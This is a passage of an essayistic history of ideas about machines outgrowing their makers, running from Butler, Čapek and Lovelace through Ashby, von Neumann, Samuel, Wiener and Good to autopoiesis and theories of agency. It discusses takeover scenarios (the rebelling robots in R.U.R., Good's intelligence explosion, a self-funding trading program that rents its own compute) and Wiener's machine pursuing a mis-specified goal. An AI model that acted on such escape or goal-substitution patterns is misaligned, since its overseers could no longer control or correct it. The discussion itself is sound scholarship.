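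The treatise first argues that anyone who had seen the earth as a hot, cooling ball would have denied that conscious creatures could ever come from it, yet they did. It then gives the example of an insect-eating flower, which closes on a fly but ignores a drop of rain. Either some apparently mechanical behaviour like this already contains a germ of consciousness, in which case the higher machines may have it too, or conscious people descended from things with none, in which case conscious machines could descend from the present ones. The only apparent obstacle to such descent, according to *Erewhon*, is that machines do not seem to reproduce.

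Butler answers the objection that machines need people to reproduce by comparing them to red clover, which cannot set seed until a bumblebee carries its pollen. Nobody says that clover has no reproductive system, because the bee is part of it, and Butler thinks people play the same part for machines. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, a history of the idea of evolving machines, point out that he was describing reproduction by groups. He compared a complicated machine to a city or a society, and also to ants, among which only some members of a colony breed. A lathe need not make another lathe, as long as machines together make more machines. In *Erewhon*, Butler replies to the complaint that offspring should resemble their parents by pointing out that a butterfly's egg becomes a caterpillar before it becomes another butterfly.

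Clover depends on bumblebees for pollination, so needing help from another species does not seem to prevent a thing from reproducing. But a bumblebee only carries the pollen, and the instructions for building a clover plant are in the seed. In 1872 the instructions for building a steam engine were in drawings and in engineers' heads, so people supplied the machines' heredity as well as helping them reproduce. Anyone who could withhold the drawings would therefore have a kind of power over steam engines that bees do not have over clover.

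Butler's other main argument is that people would not withhold their labour from machines. He says machines have "preyed upon man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests". As Taylor and Dorin explain, he thought the market drove the improvement of machines, because people make money from better ones and so put enormous labour into developing them. He feared that human bodies would degenerate as machines made physical strength matter less. He guessed that if people lost every tool, the knowledge of how to make more, and all machine-made food, they would be extinct in six weeks.

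In this version, people keep the machines running because stopping them would do harm, and the harm grows as each generation relies on them more. The argument works even if machines want nothing. *Erewhon* presents the speed of the machines' improvement as frightening, though Butler did not fear any machine of his own day. The treatise recommends stopping this improvement "while we can still check it". The people in the novel do stop it, so they have not quite lost control, but they fight a civil war that is said to have halved the population.

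### Nobody chose the result

An obvious objection is that people make every improvement to a machine on purpose. The biologist François Jacob, whom Wasserman quotes, thought this separated engineering from evolution, because an engineer works from a plan and foresees the product, while natural selection is more like a tinkerer who makes something workable from whatever is at hand. If he is right, Butler's machines have a conscious designer at every stage, and comparing them with evolving animals is misleading.

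Darwin had already described a case between the two, in which people consciously choose which animals to breed but nobody chooses the breed that results. He called this unconscious selection, as distinct from the work of breeders who set out to create a new variety. A man who keeps pointers tries to get good dogs and breeds from his best ones, but "has no wish or expectation of permanently altering the breed". After centuries of this, the breed has changed anyway. Wasserman also quotes Darwin on the fantail pigeon, an ornamental breed with a huge tail. The person who first picked out a bird with a slightly larger tail "never dreamed what the descendants of that pigeon would become".

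Wasserman, a psychologist, thinks many artefacts developed in this way. His best example is the violin. Nia and colleagues measured the sound holes of 470 violins and traced how makers moved from the round openings of tenth-century fiddles to the long f-shaped holes of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, which made the instruments louder. The change was so gradual that they attributed it to small accidents in copying, followed by a preference for the more powerful instruments. But the change would also have been gradual if makers had deliberately cut the holes a little longer and listened to the result, so the measurements cannot show that they acted without intention. Wasserman also suggests that explanations of human invention may not need design or intention at all. The violins do not support that claim, but Butler needs only the weaker one that no tenth-century fiddle maker was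 trying to make a Stradivarius, which is surely true.

The pointers and violins matter to the argument from dependence because they show that "conscious designer" can mean someone who knows what a thing is for or someone who plans the form it eventually takes. The dog owner and the violin maker both know what their dogs and violins are for, so in the short run the purpose of these things still depends on people, even though no one planned the form they developed over the long run.

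That alone gives a thing no power over anyone. A pigeon fancier who tires of fantails can stop breeding them. Butler's conclusion follows only if an unplanned result is also very hard to reverse, so he needs the argument about reliance too. Suppose a mill owner buys power looms to undercut a rival, and the rival has to buy them too or close. After fifty years nobody in the district can weave by hand, and the town may be unable to clothe itself without the looms. Each buyer made a conscious and sensible choice, but no one intended this result, and the town cannot easily undo it.

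E. M. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence on *The Machine Stops* (1909), a story in which people live underground and a worldwide machine supplies everything they need. Taylor and Dorin describe its "mending apparatus", which repairs the rest of the machine until the apparatus itself breaks down and civilisation collapses. The machine's failure would have ruined these people whether or not it had ever had goals, so reliance on a machine can be fatal without giving the machine any power to achieve goals.

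### Marx on products that govern their producers

Karl Marx drew a similar conclusion about a whole economy in the first volume of *Capital* (1867). He thought that the products of people's hands govern them under capitalism, as the products of their brains do in religion. Workers make goods, and their employers put part of the proceeds into more machinery and materials. The growth of this capital, which the workers' own labour produced, then determines how many workers employers will hire and what they will pay.

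On Marx's account employers cannot simply change those terms either, because one who pays much more than the others will lose business to them. So the products have power over everyone involved, though a warehouse of cloth has no goals and makes no choices. If this counts as domination, a thing can dominate without being an agent. Pettit's followers would again reply that people do the dominating, *through* capital. That seems a better description of many relations between a particular boss and a particular worker. It fits less well when every employer would like to stop but would lose business by stopping first.

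Whether Marx's case meets the definition used here depends on who "the makers" are. No single worker or employer can take the power back, but Marx thought the workers could by acting together, so he did not consider the loss permanent. Butler's call to destroy every machine has the same difficulty, since one person who smashes a loom loses the loom and leaves all the other machines in place.

### Marshall's machine and Čapek's robots

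Butler and Marx both kept people in the process, but Alfred Marshall, later one of the founders of neoclassical economics, imagined removing them. In about 1867 he read a paper called *Ye Machine* to a discussion club at Cambridge. Taylor and Dorin describe its subject as, in modern terms, a robot. The robot's brain is a large number of wheels of different sizes, joined by bands that tighten whenever two wheels move at the same time, so that one movement comes to set off another. This lets it learn by association, and Marshall explains how it might also learn from the good or bad results of its actions.

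Marshall adds that the machine might make others like itself. Accidents would make the copies slightly different, the ones best suited to their surroundings would "supply themselves most easily with fuel", and these would probably last longest. Natural selection would then be in full operation, he writes, because it "involves only purely mechanical agencies". He does not say how the machine would copy itself, and nobody worked that out in detail until John von Neumann in the 1940s. The paper was not published until 1994, so few people can have known of it.

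Butler's machines survive if people find them useful, so people continue to influence what machines become, even if they do so carelessly. By contrast, Marshall's machines survive if they get fuel. Suppose someone built the first one to polish brass. A descendant that looked for coal instead of polishing would leave more copies than one that kept polishing, and after enough generations the whole population might be good at finding coal and useless for polishing. The population would still exist because someone built the first machine, but its abilities would no longer come from that person's intentions. The machines would also fuel and replace themselves, so they would not depend on people for upkeep.

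In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", the machines have gained only part of this independence. The robots are made of artificial living material, so they may not count as "non-biological". They do nearly all the work in the factory that produces more robots, and people hold only the senior posts. But the robots do not have the formula for the living material, which the factory's founder wrote down and the managers keep in a safe. Taylor and Dorin compare this formula to the robots' DNA. It also plays the same role as the engineers' drawings for Butler's steam engines.

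One of the factory's scientists experiments with giving the robots more human feelings, including pain and irritability. They come to despise people, rebel and surround the factory. Taylor and Dorin call the formula the humans' only bargaining chip, because without it the robots will die out as the existing ones wear out. This is the strongest form of dependence of upkeep, since the robots cannot replace themselves and their makers have the only copy of the instructions. The makers then discover that one of them has burned the formula, hoping to end robot production. The robots kill everyone in the factory except one builder, then beg him to rediscover the formula, which he does not know how to do.

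## Whether a machine can exceed its designer, 1948 to 1965

Butler and Marshall wrote about machines that nobody could yet build. In June 1948 a computer in Manchester ran a program held in its own electronic memory. After that, people could test some of the old claims about machines and their makers by writing a program and seeing what it did. The most debated of these claims was already a century old.

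### Lovelace's remark and Turing's replies

Charles Babbage, an English mathematician, designed the Analytical Engine in the 1830s, a general-purpose calculating machine controlled by punched cards, but he never finished building it. Ada Lovelace translated an article about the Engine and, in her *Notes by the Translator* (1843), warned readers against exaggerated ideas of its powers. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

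Lovelace allowed that the Analytical Engine could produce something unfamiliar. In an earlier note she suggests that it might compose elaborate music, if someone could express the relations between notes in a form it could work on. Her limit concerns what people "know how to order" it to do, which could mean that they must know the result or only that they must know how to describe the task. Someone who orders a machine to print the best reply to a chess opening must already know the reply, but she can order it to try many replies and keep whichever wins most often if she knows only what winning is. On the second reading, machines could find things their makers did not know even if Lovelace was right about every machine ever built.

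In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the evidence available to Lovelace did not rule out a machine that learned. To the claim that a machine could never do anything really new, he replied that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow from what they were taught. He also rejected the claim that a machine could never surprise anyone, saying that machines often surprised him, largely because he worked out what to expect from them too hastily and made mistakes.

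The reply about surprise is weak by itself, since a ladder that slips also surprises the person standing on it. Turing expected his critics to credit the surprise to the person surprised. His better point was that people wrongly assume that a mind that grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once. A programmer can write every line of a program and still not know what it will do. This weakens the case for dependence of purpose, which relied partly on the maker having the whole design in mind.

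Turing mainly proposed building a machine with something like a child's mind and educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. He compared the process to evolution. The experimenter would alter the child machine, see how well it learned, and keep the better versions. He thought this should be faster than natural selection because an intelligent experimenter can guess which alterations will help. He added that the teacher would often know little about what was going on inside the machine.

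He also thought that a learning machine should probably include something random, and he gave a puzzle to show why. Someone wants to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. She can count up from 51, or she can guess at random until a number works. Either way, she needs to be able to test each number, but she doesn't need to know beforehand that the answer is 81.

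In a talk from about 1951, Turing said that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*. His replies to Lovelace's objection concern what a machine can learn, so they do not establish that machines will take control.

### Ashby's chess player

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and cyberneticist, challenged Descartes's principle that a cause must contain at least as much as its effect in a 1952 paper, "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?" Chess is a convenient test because people seldom dispute who won. Ashby drew on Darwin to argue that the machine could outplay its designer. A designer who cannot specify good play can still build a machine that generates variations at random and keeps the ones that win.

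Suppose a chess program has 20 switches, each turning one habit of play on or off, such as castling early. There are 1,048,576 ways to set them. Suppose 1,000 of these settings would beat the designer, but she has no idea which. If the program tries 5,000 settings at random, the chance that at least one of them would beat her is about 99%. She then has a machine that outplays her, though she could not have said how to set the switches.

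The result depends heavily on how common good settings are. If only one setting would beat her, 5,000 random trials have about 1 chance in 200 of including it. But if each switch affected the number of games won independently of the others, the program could test the switches one at a time, and 20 comparisons would be enough. Such searches therefore work best when a partial improvement raises the score.

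The test also has to distinguish skill from luck. Without draws, a player as strong as its opponent will win at least 60 games out of 100 about 3% of the time. So if all 5,000 settings were as good as the designer, about 140 would look clearly better by luck, and the program would have to test those again. A machine that has played only its designer may also have learned just to exploit her particular weaknesses.

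The designer supplied the switches, the rules and the test, but the candidates were generated at random and judged by their results in games. Descartes's principle does not rule out a machine that exceeds its designer, because the principle concerns the *total* cause, and the designer was only part of it.

Marks correctly replied that the solution falls within a range the programmer built in. But in the example that range has about a million members, and the designer could not tell the good ones from the bad, so building in the range did not amount to finding the solution.

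In 1956 Ashby extended the argument from chess to intelligence in general. If intelligence is mostly a matter of selecting the right answer from many, a machine that selects better than its designer has amplified her intelligence, much as an engine amplifies its operator's strength. This conclusion depends on his account of intelligence, which leaves out deciding what to look for. The chess argument does not depend on that account. In it, the designer still supplies the aim of winning, and the machine finds for itself how to win.

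### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

Ashby's machine could improve its play but could not build anything. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to know whether a machine could make another machine as complex as itself. He discussed the problem in a lecture in Pasadena in September 1948 and again at the University of Illinois in December 1949.

He began with an argument that a manufactured thing ought to be simpler than whatever makes it. A machine that builds another seems to need a complete plan of it, plus the equipment to carry out that plan, so it must contain more than its product. This seems true in factories, where a lathe is more complicated than a bolt. But organisms do not get simpler with each generation, and over long periods many lineages have become more complicated.

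Von Neumann's solution has four parts, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the subject, calls a deceptively simple architecture:

- A is a universal constructor. Given a description of any machine that its parts can make up, it builds that machine.
- B is a copier, which duplicates a description without acting on it.
- C is a controller, which operates A and B in the right order.
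- The fourth part is a written description of A, B and C.

To reproduce the machine, C first gives the description to A, which follows it and builds a new A, B and C. Then C gives the same description to B, which copies it. C attaches the copy to the new machine and releases the new machine. The offspring has everything its parent had, including the description.

Using the description twice avoids an infinite regress. If a machine had to contain a full plan of itself, the plan would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on forever. Von Neumann's description covers only A, B and C, not itself. The offspring still gets a description because B copies it as a string of marks, without interpreting it. A few years later, biologists found that cells use DNA in these two ways, as instructions for making proteins and as something to copy.

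This arrangement also allows inheritance. Suppose the description includes an extra device, such as a drill. If an accident alters the part of the description that specifies the drill, the next machine will have a different drill, and so will all its descendants, because B copies the altered description. An accident to the drill itself affects only that machine. An accident to the part of the description that specifies A, B or C will usually produce a machine that cannot reproduce. Unlike Paley's self-copying watch, which had no need of variation, von Neumann's automaton can vary and still reproduce, so it supplies the mechanism that Marshall left out in 1867.

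*From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, explains that von Neumann wanted machines that could reproduce, do useful tasks, and take on more complex tasks as they evolved. He claimed that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can only make machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it can make more complex ones, in a process that can become explosive.

Von Neumann came close to proving only part of this. He designed a self-reproducing automaton on an endless grid of squares, in which each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its neighbours. He died in 1957 with the manuscript unfinished, and his colleague Arthur Burks completed it for publication in 1966. *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (Pesavento, 1995) credits James Thatcher with completing parts of the constructor that von Neumann had not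 worked out, and describes a version that runs on a computer, using slightly extended rules. So the argument that a machine must contain more than its product is false. But the proof does not show whether a factory could build a copy of itself from steel, because squares on a grid need no materials and never wear out.

A constructor can also build something more complex than itself if it is given a long enough description, because the constructor stays the same size however long the description is. The difficulty is explaining where the longer description comes from. A person could write it, but then a designer supplies the extra complexity. It could also build up through accidental changes that happen to be useful. Von Neumann showed that such changes would be inherited, but not that useful ones would be common enough for complexity to grow. He also had no agreed measure of complexity for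 stating the claim.

Later work has clarified von Neumann's threshold. Christopher Langton showed that a pattern can reproduce without being able to build everything, so reproduction does not require a universal constructor. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes the comment that universality is "absurdly overkill" for that purpose. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* gives each entity a rank that reflects its capacity to produce further generations. It proves that this rank falls from parent to offspring in most cases, but that a line above a certain threshold can avoid the decline. This result addresses the first half of von Neumann's claim. The second half, that growth can continue without limit, remains a conjecture about what would happen in a particular environment.

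### Samuel's checkers program

By the end of the 1950s, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that learned to play checkers (draughts) better than he did. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reported that the learning took 8 or 10 hours of machine time. Samuel gave the program the rules, a "sense of direction" and an incomplete list of factors that might matter, such as how freely the pieces could move. He did not specify how much each factor mattered, or whether it was good or bad.

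The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it found there by multiplying each factor by a weight and adding the results. To learn the weights, it compared a position's immediate score with the score it got by looking further ahead. For example, a position might score 10 at first, but the best line of play from it might lead to a position that scored only 4. The first score was then too high, so the program reduced the weights of the factors that had raised it. It trained by playing against a copy of itself with fixed weights, and when the learning version won, the copy took over its weights.

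Samuel gave the program a sense of direction by keeping the weight for being ahead in pieces fixed. Otherwise, the program could have made all its scores agree by setting every weight to zero, and it would have learned nothing.

He also tried having the program memorise positions. After storing about 53,000 of them, the program played openings and endings well but the middle game poorly, and Samuel rated it a "better-than-average novice". In a follow-up paper, he reported that a much improved version still could not outplay checkers masters, and Samuel was not a master himself. He had also chosen the list of factors, and he said that nobody had found a satisfactory way for the program to invent its own.

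Samuel's program outplayed him at checkers, so the answer to Ashby's question is yes for that game. The result also shows that Lovelace's phrase should be read to include orders to learn, since Samuel knew how to order the program to learn but not how to order it to play better than he did.

### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) used checkers programs like Samuel's to attack a popular argument. It held that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it, so a machine must always remain subject to people, who can interfere at any time and change its policy. He complained that people had dismissed Butler's predictions on that basis.

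Wiener rejected both the premise that machines lack originality and the inference that people therefore keep control of them. He said that the programs showed originality in their tactics and even in how they weighted their strategy. He also argued that the inference would fail even if the premise were true. He accepted that people may be able, in principle, to understand any machine they build. But they may take longer to understand it than the machine takes to act, so their criticism can arrive long after it would have been useful.

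He compared this to ataxia, a disorder in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. Similarly, people may be able to switch a machine off without knowing that they should. An automatic bottle factory could bankrupt its owner without being intelligent or wanting anything, if it filled a warehouse with bottles he could not sell before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

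Wiener's most serious example is a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. It would have to learn from war games, because nobody could train it on real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win the game and sacrifice the country. He concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

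Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In the passages collected in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and, malfunctions aside, outputs only what people have put in. Any intentions it appears to have are either those the programmer specified in advance or "subsidiary intentions" derived from these by the programmer's rules. He thought that anyone who denied this must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

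Samuel's claim that nothing comes out that has not been put in is hard to reconcile with his own experiment. He had written that the signs and weights of the factors were "unknown and unspecified", and the program found values that let it play better than he did. The claim is true if "put in" covers the learning rule and everything that followed from it, but then the programmer can have put in a great deal that she does not know about.

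The claim about subsidiary intentions holds up better. In 1959 the aim of winning was plainly Samuel's, and a program's preference for mobile pieces served that aim. After 1980, philosophers began to examine seriously whether such a purpose could ever be a machine's own. Even if Samuel was right, his account does not rule out Wiener's disaster. The war machine's programmers intended it to win the game, and it derived the loss of the country as a subsidiary step by following their rules. As with HAL, the machine's aims came from people, but that did not give those people control over it.

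His choice between magic and mechanism also leaves out a view many philosophers hold, that human choices may be wholly mechanical and still be real choices. On that view, showing that a machine is mechanical would not settle whether it could have a will.

Some of Wiener's claims are weaker than his argument about time. He said that the checkers programs "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. Samuel could not predict the program's moves, but he could turn off the computer or erase the weights, and the program influenced nothing beyond the board. The program outperformed its maker, and Wiener overstated this by calling it an escape from control.

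The comparison with slavery is also doubtful. Wiener says people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and subservience do not go together. He imagines a clever Greek slave who in practice directs his duller Roman master. But the Greek had wants of his own before he was enslaved, which is why his intelligence threatened his master's control. The comparison does not show that intelligence alone would give a machine such wants, only that a master who cannot follow his adviser's reasoning has to trust the adviser or do without the advice.

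Wiener said that the catastrophe Butler foresaw was coming nearer as machines improved, but that for a long time there would be some level of thought at which the brain was better. This is more cautious than the reading in Hong (2004), *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, that Wiener was announcing that Butler's fiction had become reality. In an interview, U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness", meaning that people did not bother to find out what machines could and could not do. Samuel's view on this point was similar.

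In comments he drafted on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener's later writings showed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that these fears were largely unjustified. He preferred the earlier paper, in which Wiener wrote that machines threaten people only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not through any independent will. Samuel thought this was still true in 1981, though computers had become much more powerful. But a machine that launches missiles because someone wrote the wrong scoring rule also embodies human shortcomings, so Wiener could have kept the sentence in his 1960 article without withdrawing any of his warnings.

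Other critics in the 1960s were more concerned about the people who operate machines than about the people who design them. According to Hong, Lewis Mumford, an American writer on technology and cities, argued in 1964 that automation was removing the one serious weakness large centralised systems had always had, their dependence on human beings who might resist or disobey. This affects the upkeep version of the argument from dependence, because workers who run a system can refuse to continue, and each job a machine takes over leaves fewer people able to refuse. But the first to benefit from a workforce that never disobeys would be whoever gives the orders, so Mumford's argument does not imply that the system will turn against its owners.

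### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, combined the question of skill with that of machines that make machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

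The first step is sound if a machine meets the definition of ultraintelligent. A machine far better at designing machines than the people who designed it could very probably improve on their work. Good did not need to show that a mind can understand something greater than itself, because Ashby and Samuel had already given reasons to think a designer can improve on what she understands.

Repeating the step is less certain, so Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. If each machine designs a successor that is 10% better by some measure, then after 50 generations the machines are more than a hundred times better than the first. But if improvements get harder to find and the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no machine will ever be more than about 21% better than the first. Good's definition does not determine which pattern to expect. That depends on how quickly design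 problems get harder, and on whether new machines need slow experiments or expensive factories, which a better designer may still have to wait for.

Good's argument extends the case of the imaginary Volkswagen AI over many generations. People would still be the remote origin of the hundredth machine, as Paley's watchmaker was of the hundredth watch. But Paley's watches all followed the same plan, whereas each designer in Good's sequence adds something. The hundredth machine might still serve the purposes of the people who built the first, if every machine in between had passed on those purposes accurately. Good wrote decades before AI systems began to help build other AI systems, and he had no evidence about how reliably they would pass them on.

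Good wanted people to build the machine. He opened his paper by stating that the survival of humanity depends on the early construction of one, and he called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* omits this condition, which makes Good sound more confident than he was. The condition is odd, because people would be asking the machine how to control it, and they could rely on its answer only if it was already on their side.

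In an earlier essay, Good (1962) considered the risk of conflict between several such machines. He thought it desirable that there eventually be only one, under United Nations control, and guessed that all this would happen in 1978. If America and Russia each built a machine first, he expected the two machines to meet at a summit conference and "presumably decide to connect themselves together into a single machine". He half-jokingly suggested this as a route to world government, but did not say what the two countries would do if they disagreed with the machines' decision.

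## Self-maintenance as a condition of agency, since the 1970s

In the early 1970s two Chilean biologists, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, asked what kind of organisation makes a thing alive. Later theorists used their answer to explain what makes a thing an agent. In these theorists' view, a machine that does not maintain itself has nothing at stake, so any purpose it serves must belong to somebody else.

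### Autopoiesis

Maturana and Varela called their theory autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making". Their main example is the living cell. Reactions inside a cell make its membrane, which decays if the reactions stop. The membrane holds the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue.

Maturana and Varela called ordinary machines allopoietic, or "other-making", because they produce something other than themselves. A car factory makes cars, and a car provides transport but does not make its own pistons. Their contrast between such machines and living things resembles Kant's between the watch and the tree, but it leaves out purposes. They held that a cell has no aims and that people attribute aims to it when they describe it. They also called living things machines, and saw no reason in principle why people could not design one. The original theory therefore does not support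 the idea that a designed thing must be a mere instrument.

In 1974 Humberto Maturana, Francisco Varela and Ricardo Uribe published a computer model of autopoiesis, the process by which a system keeps producing its own parts. Particles move about on a grid, and a catalyst turns pairs of them into links. The links join into a chain, which can close around the catalyst to form a membrane. Links decay at random, leaving gaps in the chain. Particles can pass through the chain but new links cannot, so spare links collect inside and can fill the gaps. The simulated cell repairs its membrane but not the computer it runs on, which someone else has to repair. Theorists still disagree about whether a pattern like this maintains itself or only depicts something that does.

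Self-production does not seem to be enough for agency. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk (2024) asks how a bacterium differs from a hurricane or a candle flame, which also sustain themselves by drawing on their surroundings. Part of the answer comes from Ezequiel Di Paolo, a theorist of cognition, who distinguishes self-production from adaptation. An adaptive system changes its behaviour when conditions threaten it. A flame melts the wax that fuels it, but does not seek more when the wax runs low.

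### Three conditions on agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde gave the most precise version of the view in *Defining Agency* (2009). They thought most definitions of an agent relied on words such as "action" and "goal" without explaining them. They proposed three conditions that they considered individually necessary and jointly sufficient for agency.

The first is individuality. An agent must mark itself off from its surroundings without needing an observer to do it. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. Following the philosopher Hans Jonas, Barandiaran and colleagues say that people give artefacts their identity in this way. They add that if every individual needed an observer to pick it out, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. This regress shows that some individuals must mark themselves off,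 but not that all agents must, so it does not by itself rule out artefacts as agents.

The second condition, interactional asymmetry, is that the agent must be a source of activity. Supplying the energy cannot be the test, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Nor can the movement itself, since someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move in nearly the same way. What the diver does is change the conditions under which she and her surroundings affect each other. They write this as three equations:

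dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions governing how they interact. The first two lines are symmetrical because the system and the environment each change in a way that depends on both. The third line breaks the symmetry because, for a period T, the state of the system changes some of the conditions, p. For example, solid ground holds a diver up before she dives. Her muscles then push her over the edge, and from then on gravity and air resistance govern what happens. The paper describes this account of asymmetry as incomplete, and it is often unclear what should count as a condition and what as an ordinary part of the state.

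The third condition, normativity, is that the activity must be able to succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. A planet does not meet this condition, because it cannot fail to obey gravity. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they are not her actions, because they serve no norm of hers. A cold kitten does have a norm, since it will die if its temperature falls too far, but when its mother pulls it closer, the mother is acting and not the kitten.

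Tomczyk reports that the cognitive scientist Fred Cummins raised a difficulty with the kitten example. If an observer treats the mother and her kittens as one system, the movement comes from inside it, and the family seems to meet all three conditions. So where an agent begins and ends still depends partly on the observer.

Barandiaran and colleagues then describe an organisation that would meet the conditions. It is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, helps to sustain at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. The network must also adjust its interactions with its environment in ways that help keep some of those processes going.

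### A bacterium, a thermostat and a software agent

On this account, a bacterium swimming towards sugar is an agent. Its metabolism builds its membrane and the rotating filaments that move it. It tends to keep going while the sugar concentration rises, and changes direction more often when the concentration falls. It has no map and, as far as anyone can tell, no way of knowing that it is moving through space, but it controls its own swimming, and the swimming helps to keep it alive. It is not acting when water merely seeps through its membrane, so a thing is an agent only in particular interactions.

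A thermostat arguably meets the asymmetry condition for agency, because by closing a circuit it changes how the boiler and the room affect each other. But it fails the individuality condition. The room's temperature bends a metal strip, the strip switches the boiler, and the boiler heats the room. This is a kind of loop, but the strip does not decay when someone takes it out. The thermostat also fails the normativity condition, because its 20-degree setting is the householder's preference, and it would last just as well in a room at 10 degrees.

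Most software agents fail the self-maintenance condition for similar reasons. The operators of a share-trading program, for example, decide whether "the agent" means the code, one running copy or the whole set of servers. If they stop the program, its file survives unchanged. A losing trade reduces the owner's savings but does not harm the program.

The program would come much closer to meeting the 2009 definition if it had to pay for its own computing out of its profits, restarted any part that crashed, rented more machines when it could afford them, and traded more cautiously when money was short. Its trading and computing would then depend on each other, and both would stop if either failed for long. The definition does not require these processes to be chemical. The program would still rely on other people's hardware and electricity, much as a bacterium relies on sugar it did not make.

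A footnote by Barandiaran and colleagues contains a possible objection to this program. They say that a subsystem enforcing a fixed norm, whatever state the rest of the system is in, acts on the system like an outside constraint. If a programmer wrote the rule "trade cautiously when funds are low", the caution may not belong to the program. Like bacteria, the program did not choose its norms, but it will stop when its money runs out whether or not anyone wrote that rule, so one standard comes from its own situation.

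This report's working definition requires an agent to compare expected results, so it classifies some things differently from the 2009 conditions. A chess program meets the working definition but fails the 2009 conditions, because nothing it does helps to sustain it. The bacterium meets the 2009 conditions but probably does not compare expected results, and instead reacts to whether things have just got better or worse. The claim that no machine is an agent can therefore be true under one definition and false under the other, even if both sides agree on the facts about every machine.

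### Needs and goals

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, use self-maintenance to argue that AI as people now build it will never have general intelligence. Part of their argument is about goals, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Choosing a goal requires wanting something.
2. Wanting something requires having needs.
3. A thing has needs because it must keep itself going.
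4. Algorithms do not have to keep themselves going.
5. So algorithms cannot have goals of their own.

Roli and colleagues say that this has nothing to do with consciousness. On their account, bacteria choose between actions even though they have no nervous system. Jaeger (2023) similarly argued in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that living systems can set their own goals because they make themselves, while someone else has to give an algorithm its target.

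The third step is the doubtful one. Pacific salmon swim upriver to spawn and then die, and people go on hunger strike. Their goals may have grown out of needs, but they no longer serve their own survival. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this by saying that norms can also come from self-sustaining habits or cultures. That seems right, but it weakens the case against machines. If a habit can supply norms by keeping itself going, a theorist has to explain why a stable pattern of activity in a computer could not.

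Roli and colleagues also say that an algorithm's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, and not on the history of its own organisation. A commenter in *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, objects that a language model has plenty of such history, in the weights it learned in training and the text it has processed. This is a fair objection to the claim as worded, since two models with different training will answer the same question differently. Their better claim is that an organism's history produced the organism, while somebody else arranged the model's training. But that claim depends on who made the thing, which was supposed to follow from a difference in how organisms and machines work.

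A chess program can beat its opponent even if the argument about needs is sound and nothing matters to an algorithm. It picks the moves that lead to checkmate, and if its opponent blocks one line of attack, it finds another.

### Uses that no list contains

The other part of their argument is about affordances, the psychologists' term for the opportunities an object offers, such as a step that someone can climb. Roli and colleagues point out that objects have uses nobody intended. An engine block drives a car, but it can also be a tractor chassis, a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles in its cylinders, or a surface for cracking coconuts. They claim that nobody could list all its uses in advance or deduce one use from another.

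They argue that an algorithm works only with the objects, properties and operations that its makers defined, at least implicitly. It can combine these in an enormous number of ways, as a child can combine building bricks. But a child who finds scissors and sticky tape is no longer limited to the bricks, whereas an algorithm, in their view, cannot go beyond its predefined units. They conclude that "Algorithms cannot jury-rig", or improvise a solution from whatever is at hand.

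They consider a robot that has to open a coconut when the only tool in reach is an engine block. The robot might learn from random movements that the block is hard and has sharp corners, but it would not know that hardness was worth noticing and that moving the block to the left was not. If a solution takes several steps and none brings visible progress, the robot cannot tell whether it is getting closer, so it would depend on luck for an unknown length of time.

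This is a difficulty for search by trial and error. If nothing improved until every switch was right, Ashby's designer would again have to try about a million combinations.

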